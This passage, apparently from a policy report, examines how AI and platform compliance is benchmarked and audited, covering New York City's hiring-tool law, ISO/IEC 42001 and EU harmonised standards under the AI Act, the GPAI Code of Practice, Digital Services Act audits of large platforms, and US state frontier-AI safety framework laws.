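The department relied mostly on complaints and received few. To make a useful complaint, an applicant must know that an employer used a tool, and an employer that illegally gives no notice keeps the applicant from finding out. In June 2025, the department's commissioner told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and was taking "an education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

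In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Posing as members of the public, the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

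The Comptroller also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Assessing these matters takes more judgement than dividing one rate by another, and the department had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

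The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells these audits, report that the department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. These were the measures most likely to reach employers that had published nothing.

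Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller disagreed, and the department's own check of 32 companies suggests that it could at least review public documents without waiting for a complaint.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in the autumn, emphasised enforcing existing laws. However, the department must divide its attention between hiring tools and pricing and subscription practices,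 and extra investigators will still have to work out how much weight each employer gives to a score.

Wright and colleagues would remove that difficulty by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest collecting reports centrally and setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. Connecticut's new law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, draws on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Connecticut courts may consider an employer's own bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers an incentive for testing that New York's law lacks.

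## Benchmarks from standards bodies: ISO standards and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers everything from exam-marking software to AI in medical devices, so its requirements are much more general than New York City's formula, which measures one property of one kind of software. For example, a "high-risk" system, meaning one whose failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act leaves standards bodies to work out what such phrases mean in practice. These are mostly private organisations in which experts negotiate technical rules for AI, as well as for products such as plugs and lifts.

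### How a committee makes a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. ISO shares a committee on AI with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. A national body proposes a standard, experts from the member countries write drafts, and the countries comment until they are ready to vote. A full draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote, eight noes defeat a draft that the other 22 support. Drafters therefore have good reason to choose wording that nobody strongly opposes, such as "appropriate" instead of a figure like 99%.

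Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, develop standards in a similar way. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts join through their national standards bodies. Once a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through a national body during a public enquiry. The members then normally hold a formal vote.

Employers usually pay for the experts' time and travel, which favours companies that can spare staff for years of meetings. Standards bodies cover part of their costs by selling the finished texts. The EU subsidises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover work on all kinds of standards. The European Commission listed the grants in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

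### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. It resembles ISO's older standards for quality and information security. To comply, a company must decide which of its activities the management system covers, give named people responsibility for AI and set criteria for acceptable risk. It must assess its risks against those criteria, assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, and deal with the problems it finds. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, and the company must justify leaving any out.

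A company that wants certification to an ISO standard hires a certification body, since ISO doesn't certify anyone itself. The certification body reads the company's documents, visits to see whether staff follow them, and normally returns each year for a smaller check. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certification bodies.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no safety threshold of its own, so developers with very different thresholds could both earn the certificate. Suppose one developer decides to release any chatbot whose safeguards block at least 60% of requests for help with weapons, while another requires 99%. In both cases, the auditor checks that managers approved the criterion, that staff tested the chatbot against it, and that somebody dealt with the failures. A certificate is evidence that a company keeps records and has put someone in charge, which makes any later audit of its models easier,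 but it doesn't show that the models are safe.

As with other audits, a company can keep a weak area out of scope, for instance by certifying the division that sells AI to banks but not the one that trains its largest models. Customers should ask for the scope and the list of excluded controls.

### NIST's voluntary framework

The US counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, is free to read. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, released it in 2023. It groups good practice under four headings: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out where and how people will use a system), measure (test and track its risks) and manage (act on them). NIST wrote it as guidance, offers no certificate for following it, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

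State legislators nonetheless use the framework as a baseline for binding rules, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, calls it the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Coalition overlooks ISO/IEC 42001, but the framework clearly appeals to legislatures that don't want to write their own.

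NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is harder to turn into law than to cite. A statute that simply ordered companies to follow the framework would leave auditors to decide what counted as following it. NIST is also updating the text, so a state law that names the 2023 edition will have an outdated benchmark. If the law names the latest edition instead, NIST, a federal agency, can change companies' duties under it without any vote in the state.

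### How a European standard gains legal force

Since 1985, the EU has set "essential requirements" in its product laws and used harmonised standards to supply the technical detail.

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced its request in 2025. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts but can't vote and don't draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. Once CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and the request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

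Publication creates a presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the AI Act, which means authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As the European Commission's request makes clear, the presumption extends only to the subjects in the standard's text, so following a standard on logging creates no presumption about accuracy. A company may comply in another way, but it must then prove that its method is good enough. The presumption matters most in a dispute, because an authority that doubts the compliance of a company following the standard has to produce the evidence.

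If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" with much the same legal effect. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any but was willing to reconsider if finished standards fell short.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes how the draft turned Article 17 of the Act into controls on governance, documentation and evidence that a company can put in place and audit. The standard covers a company's procedures, so the claim in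 CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is generous. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 can't by itself establish that a particular system is accurate or secure.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved years, but the Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the first official sign of a mismatch to May 2024, five months after ISO and the IEC published the standard. The Commission's main reason was a different understanding of risk. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants who never find out, the harm is considerable, but the vendor may still meet its objectives. The gap is narrower in practice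 than the definitions suggest, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on people. Still, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a vendor no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

### When a company may check itself

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

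For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and education, the company checks its own compliance. It confirms that its quality management system and technical documentation meet the requirements, signs a declaration and puts the system on sale. Hiring software that needs an independent audit every year in New York City will therefore need no outside check in the EU, although the EU's requirements go far beyond the one ratio measured in New York's audit.

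Biometric systems such as face recognition have stricter rules. A company that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may check its own system or hire a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. If the standards don't exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.

AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for that product. Some of these procedures let manufacturers check their own compliance if they apply harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows this only if the manufacturer has applied standards or common specifications covering every one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging.

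The standards therefore affect whether an outsider checks a system, as well as what the check covers. Once JTC 21 finishes its work, some companies that would have needed an outside assessment will be able to assess themselves instead. That may be reasonable if the standards are precise enough for authorities to verify these self-assessments later. If the standards are vague, a company's own interpretation of terms such as "appropriate" will replace an outside assessor's judgment.

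### Late standards and postponed duties

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. Several standards that deal more directly with the behaviour of AI systems were still drafts in mid-2026. The dates below come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

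| Standard | Subject | Public enquiry | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | May 2026 | No date given |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | From 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | From 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |

The logging draft was due to reach this stage in February 2025 and arrived 15 months late. The cybersecurity draft was about eight months late.

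Late standards helped to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI. These duties were to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the change. The standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. The dates might therefore have moved even if the standards had been on time.

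The new timetable leaves little room for delay. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard on schedule and the Commission works at the same speed, it will have legal force around the start of September 2027, three months before the first duties apply. If it is delayed by half as long as the last delay, the duties will apply before the standard has legal force.

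Companies that send experts to JTC 21 also gain time when the committee runs late. This gives them an awkward incentive, but it isn't evidence of deliberate delay, and a committee with 35 documents in progress has plenty of innocent reasons to be slow. Postponement has a lasting effect because a system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly.

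### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The high-risk standards don't cover the duties that the Act places on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. For those duties, the EU used a quicker instrument, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, appointed independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment. The experts published the final text in July 2025, about ten months after the work began, while JTC 21 took more than five years to get its first standard into the Official Journal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to JTC 21, because the Code's drafters had to consult people but didn't have to win a vote of national standards bodies.

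The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers that sign it agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders test them too. A developer may skip the outside test only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early enough for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

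How often developers can use that exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their expertise and independence, and discussed it with 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A demanding scoring system should improve the tests that take place, but it could also leave so few qualified evaluators that more developers can truthfully report finding none.

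The AI Office, not the outside evaluator, judges whether the developer has complied with the Act, so the Code doesn't create the kind of independent audit that Illinois requires.

Commitment 8 of the Code requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for managing systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this requirement and offers a detailed checklist. It came out 15 months after the Code, and until then each developer could decide for itself what "risk assurance" involved.

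The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. To show that they comply, developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but Regulation 2026/1744 states that such codes give no presumption of conformity.

### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The European Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia.

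That figure is hard to assess. The full results are on a platform the public can't access, and the Commission has no official statistics. An "independent" might be a consultant with corporate clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to write the drafts, and companies with full-time standards staff have an advantage there.

Other groups have some influence. The EU-funded body for small businesses chairs the working group for the quality and risk management standards. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

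The Commission's better argument is that people who build AI systems know which tests are feasible and which would be useless. The campaigners want JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this rule, applied strictly, would exclude every company that sells AI.

This is a good argument against excluding companies but a poor one against disclosure. The campaigners also asked for disclosure of experts' employers and consultants' clients, which would remove nobody from the committee. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. On disclosure, the Commission argued mainly that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and that it would have to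 assess how disclosure would affect their business model. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*).

### Value choices in technical language

An engineer can measure how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified people, but technical expertise gives them no special authority to decide how often is too often. A standards committee makes that decision for society when it writes a maximum rate into a standard, and leaves it to each company when it doesn't.

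Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is hard to see how a standard on "an appropriate level of accuracy" could do both, because setting a figure such as 95% would interpret "appropriate", while omitting a figure would leave the choice open.

Elected politicians keep some control over standards. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. An objection can get a bad value choice removed, but the objectors can't write a better one into the standard, and few politicians will notice a questionable tolerance in a technical annex.

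### Paying to read the rules

Many standards are available only to buyers, even when companies need them to comply with the law. Two non-profit groups asked the European Commission for standards on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the groups in *Public.Resource.Org*. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

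The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards of this kind, but only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. On that reading, the public gained a right of access to EN 18286 in October 2026 but has no right to see the drafts, minutes or experts' contributions behind it. This limit protects the standards bodies' income, and it means outsiders can study the reasons for a committee's choice only if the committee shares them.

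The ruling doesn't help readers of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because that standard isn't part of EU law. A hospital that wants to know what a supplier's certificate covers has to buy the standard.

### Speed and consultation

Defenders of standards bodies argue that wide consultation is worth the delay, and that a standard that many countries accept saves companies from meeting a different rule in each. For AI management, the EU has given up some of that benefit by writing its own standard instead of using ISO's. Its reason was sound, but international companies may now have to satisfy both.

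Consultation has also suffered. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that urgent AI standards could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Any comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. EN 18286 seems to have had a vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists one closing in June 2026. But if a standard skips the vote, the text could go to the Commission for approval with a serious flaw, even if a consumer group had pointed it out during the enquiry and convinced everyone.

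## Benchmarks chosen by company and auditor: the EU's platform audits

The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties partly because the standards were late, but it ordered audits of the largest online platforms and search engines without waiting for standards. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires these audits every year for services that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use each month. These services include Facebook, TikTok and AliExpress, and the European Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

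Some of the Act's duties are easy to check, such as the duty to confirm receipt when somebody reports illegal content. Article 34 is far more open-ended. It requires companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and threats to elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Many of the risks involve recommender systems, the algorithms that pick which posts or videos each user sees, because a false rumour does little damage until an algorithm shows it to millions of people.

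### Who supplies the criteria

Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires each company to pay for its own audit and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. The company may not influence the auditor's methods. But before the audit starts, it must hand over the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must base the audit criteria on that information.

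For example, the Act tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Facebook's definition, given in its first audit report, starts at seven infringements in a year, with a 24-hour block as the penalty. By that benchmark, Facebook complies even if it never suspends a user who posts illegal content six times in a year. An auditor who considers three times frequent can accept the benchmark but criticise it, or can decide that Facebook has broken the law.

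The regulation allows either course but makes the first one easy. An auditor who finds a company compliant by the company's own benchmarks, but has remarks about those benchmarks, must conclude "positive with comments". Holznagel argues that the rule can only mean using compatible measurements, since Article 37 asks for an audit of compliance with the Act, not with the company's reading of it. Holznagel is right about Article 37, and an auditor who believes the company has broken the Act must still conclude "negative". But an auditor who wants to avoid arguing with a client about what the law means can easily cite the rule's wording to justify using the company's benchmarks.

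EY, which audited Facebook, agreed in its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for "defining ambiguous terms". For each duty, EY copied the text of the law as the audit criterion and added management's definition where there was one. Holznagel found no instance in which EY interpreted the Act for itself or explained why one of Meta's definitions fell short.

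### How the conclusions add up

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, with reasonable assurance. "Positive" means that the company complied. "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't affect the result. "Negative" means that it did not comply. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold for each duty, in words or numbers.

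One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A company that meets 79 duties and misses one gets the same overall result as a company that misses all 80. Auditors cannot give a qualified pass, as accountants can, and the first YouTube audit report, published by Google (2024), used the label "negative – except for" for partial compliance. This rule prevents good paperwork from offsetting a dangerous failure, but it means the overall opinion contains very little information.

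An auditor who reaches any conclusion other than "positive" can make recommendations, and must explain how any specific measures they set out would affect the materiality threshold. If a platform answered 8% of complaints late and the auditor tolerated 5%, the auditor should explain how a proposed fix would reduce the share of late answers. The company then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. It may refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative steps it has taken.

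### The first two rounds

Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of the 19 audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X instead hired FTI Consulting.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the results of that round and the next.

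| | First round (late 2024) | Second round (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, which has some interest in the conclusion as an auditor under the scheme, describes this as steady improvement. There are reasons to discount that view. The percentages for single duties add up to 100, so they leave out every duty on which an auditor declined to conclude. If an auditor gives a negative conclusion one year and none the next, the average improves even if the company has changed nothing. The second round also included four services that nobody had audited before.

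The differences between duties are more informative than the trend. In the second round, auditors gave negative conclusions to 43% of services on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to promptly tell people its decision on content they reported and how to challenge it. On Article 34(1), the duty to assess systemic risks, the figure was 5%. This is probably because auditors find fault where the law sets a specific requirement they can check, rather than because platforms are much better at judging their effect on elections than at sending notifications.

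The same contrast appears within Article 34. Its third paragraph requires companies to keep the documents behind their risk assessments, and 87% of services got a plain "positive" on this duty. For the assessment itself, only 32% got a plain "positive", while 45% got "positive with comments". KPMG attributes the many comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the risk duties and sees a need for more guidance.

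Those comments tend to concern procedure. A platform must assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, that recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out these assessments. None of the three recommendations named a feature that the platform should have assessed. To name one, the auditor would have had to decide what "critical impact" meant.

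### Two auditors and one duty

Article 34(2) requires a risk assessment to cover how parts of a service, including recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and the use of data, affect its risks. EY and FTI turned this duty into quite different criteria.

When EY audited YouTube, it inspected the scoring criteria, thresholds and reasons behind YouTube's ratings of each risk's likelihood and severity. It checked the recommender system's documentation and code and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. EY also read the rationale in YouTube's own assessment and determined that YouTube had properly considered deliberate manipulation of its service. In effect, EY required YouTube to have a reasoned method and to have followed it. Holznagel saw no clear sign that EY had questioned the scoring criteria or formed its own view of the risks.

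FTI expected X to have analysed each part of its service explicitly and to prove it. It found basic gaps on all four of the subjects above, and X could not produce a separate assessment of data-related risks that it claimed to have. FTI also challenged X's reasoning about its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. X counted the policy only as a safeguard. FTI thought it might also increase risk, because the posts stay up, and expected X to examine both effects.

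FTI gave X negative conclusions on Articles 34(2) and 35(1). No other company received a negative conclusion on its risk duties in the first round. X may have complied less than the others, as Holznagel acknowledges, and nobody has applied FTI's criteria to YouTube to check. But both FTI and EY would have required a company to produce a missing document. The difference was FTI's question about the policy, which it could ask only because it was willing to say what a good risk assessment should contain.

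Even FTI mostly found that analysis was missing, and it did not measure how often X's algorithm recommended harmful posts. EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in theirs. The delegated regulation requires auditors to test algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" or think tests are necessary. Holznagel argues that press coverage, research and whistleblowers have supplied ample grounds for doubt.

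An auditor who only reads documents can miss false explanations given to users. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. On accounts that had never left a comment, TikTok explained 34% of the videos by saying that the user had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who compared TikTok's documentation with its help pages could find them consistent and miss this. Solarova and colleagues, who studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, propose that auditors create simulated users, have them behave in set ways and record what the algorithm shows them.

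In the second round, auditors issued no negative conclusions on the duties to explain recommender systems and to offer one that doesn't rely on profiling. The auditors' conclusions on these duties cover the explanation and whether the option exists. In the first round, EY had raised no objection to the feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, although campaigners had complained that the setting did not stay on.

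### Where auditors would not conclude

EY skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, including the main risk duties and the protection of minors. KPMG skipped six for TikTok. The Commission was investigating both companies, and EY reasoned that the investigation might hold significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes the big accounting firms, had advised auditors to hold back in many such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors mainly feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

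The Act lets an auditor report that it could not reach an opinion, as long as it explains why. Evidence that another body holds and the auditor has not seen is a doubtful reason, because auditors always work without some evidence. EY itself said that Meta had cooperated fully, and FTI managed to audit X's risk duties while the Commission was investigating them. The practice also means that auditors give no opinion on the very duties that a regulator already suspects a company of breaching.

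X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties, citing the investigation, uncertainty about the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, it replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. X had been the only company with negative conclusions on its risk duties, but in the second round it received no negative conclusion on any duty.

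BDO nonetheless gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. EY faced the same situation at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. BDO's choice seems to conflict with the delegated regulation, which allows a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative.

Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress switched auditors between the rounds. Companies therefore did not generally leave strict auditors, though few of the other 17 had one.

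### What the Commission found

*EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) puts the Commission's fines under the Act at €870 million by December 2026. AliExpress accounts for €550 million, X for €120 million, and Temu, another Chinese marketplace, for the remaining €200 million. Little in these decisions can be compared with the audits, which limits the decisions' use as a test of how good the audits are.

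The Commission fined X in December 2025, days after the second-round audits came out, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to use. BDO had given no opinion on the duties under investigation, so it had neither cleared X nor identified the problem. The Commission had not yet ruled on the risk duties that FTI thought X had breached. AliExpress's first auditor had declined to reach a conclusion on the company's main risk duties, and the later fine concerned illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. Temu had published no audit report when KPMG did its count in December 2025. KPMG had also reached no conclusion on TikTok's risk duties, and the European Commission (2026) announced in November that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Act.

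The audits have hardly been checked against the Commission's own findings, the most obvious test of their accuracy, because auditors held back from judging the issues the Commission took up. None of this proves that the auditors missed anything.

The Commission also examines whether a platform's measures work. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6% over checks on unsafe products* (Rijo, 2026) describes preliminary findings from November 2026, in which the Commission told Temu that its sanctions closed single shops but did not reach traders who ran several. A trader with five shops could lose one for selling dangerous toys and keep trading through the other four. An auditor who checked only whether Temu had a sanctions policy and applied it might have been satisfied. In another case, TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after the Commission intervened, because it had launched the programme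 without the required risk assessment. That is a much stronger response than a recommendation to clarify the policy on when to do assessments.

### Whether companies carried out the recommendations

Some services improved, as far as the audits can show. Negative conclusions on manipulative design fell from about 26% of services to 5% between the rounds, and those on explaining to users why the platform restricted their content fell by as much. It is reasonable to credit the audits with part of this, since companies knew that the same firm would audit them again in a year against the same list.

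Other results worsened. The share of negative conclusions on Article 16(5), the duty to notify people of decisions, rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round but the largest share of any service in the second, with the same auditor. KPMG reports that platforms made short-term corrections to how they handle reports of illegal content, but that there is limited evidence these lasted.

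Outside evidence on the systemic risks themselves is discouraging. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the platforms' first and second published risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how companies describe and address threats to public debate and elections (EPD, *The Digital Services Act*). In *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), ECNL identified five major gaps in the assessments from 2023 to 2025 and doubted that the assessments could provide meaningful accountability. All three are campaigning organisations that want more from the platforms. Still, their conclusion fits the auditors' recommendations, because a company can write every policy its auditor asked for without changing its algorithm.

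Auditors did not always recommend measures for the company to carry out. BDO recommended none when it gave X a "positive with comments" on out-of-court disputes, so X (2025) entered "Not applicable" beside that conclusion in its response to the audit.

### Converging on a standard, or setting one's own exam

Despite the criticism, Holznagel defends the decision to leave criteria to auditors. The Act passes the question of what counts as due diligence between companies, auditors, regulators and campaigners, and each exchange makes it a little easier to resolve. Publishing a benchmark such as Facebook's seven infringements lets outsiders criticize it. Other auditors can then adopt a better one, and after a few rounds they may settle on a common practice.

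The protection of minors is the best case for this view. Article 28 requires "appropriate and proportionate measures", and in the first two rounds companies and auditors had to work out what that meant. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which a platform can no longer rely on users declaring their own age. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) said companies could use these as "comply or explain" benchmarks, but left open how far they would, since the guidelines are not binding. In the third round, whose reports companies began to publish in late 2026, most companies do measure themselves against the guidelines, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

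Pornhub chose to explain why it would not verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but Pornhub has not changed its position. An auditor with a benchmark can therefore find against a client, although FTI seems to have needed the guidelines less than most, since it had already failed Pornhub in the previous round, before they became the usual reference.

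But practice converged here because the Commission wrote a benchmark and companies adopted it. It has written none for most systemic risks, and two rounds of audits there produced many comments but no shared idea of what an adequate assessment contains. For those risks, the criticism that companies set their own benchmarks is closer to the truth, although auditors were free to set stricter ones and mostly chose not to. Before the Act was final, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) asked for the Commission and the board of national regulators to have a stronger role in defining auditing standards.

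The Commission could still change the arrangement. On 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week consultation for a review of the Act. The existing rules apply to ChatGPT for now. Its first audit period starts around December 2026, four months after its designation, and the report is due within a year. Before that audit begins, OpenAI will have to send its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

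## Benchmarks written by the developer: frontier safety frameworks

Under the EU's platform law, a company shows its benchmarks to the auditor before the audit begins. Legislatures in three US states have gone further and based their laws on a text the developer writes. A large AI developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits severe risks, and the state can fine it for departing from that framework.

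California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) inspired similar measures in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Because AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, these laws leave them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and give government bodies powers to verify their claims.

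California and New York require disclosure but not an outside audit, so if a developer skips a test it promised to run, the public may never learn of it unless an official asks or an employee speaks up. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit.

### Which developers and risks Illinois covers

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

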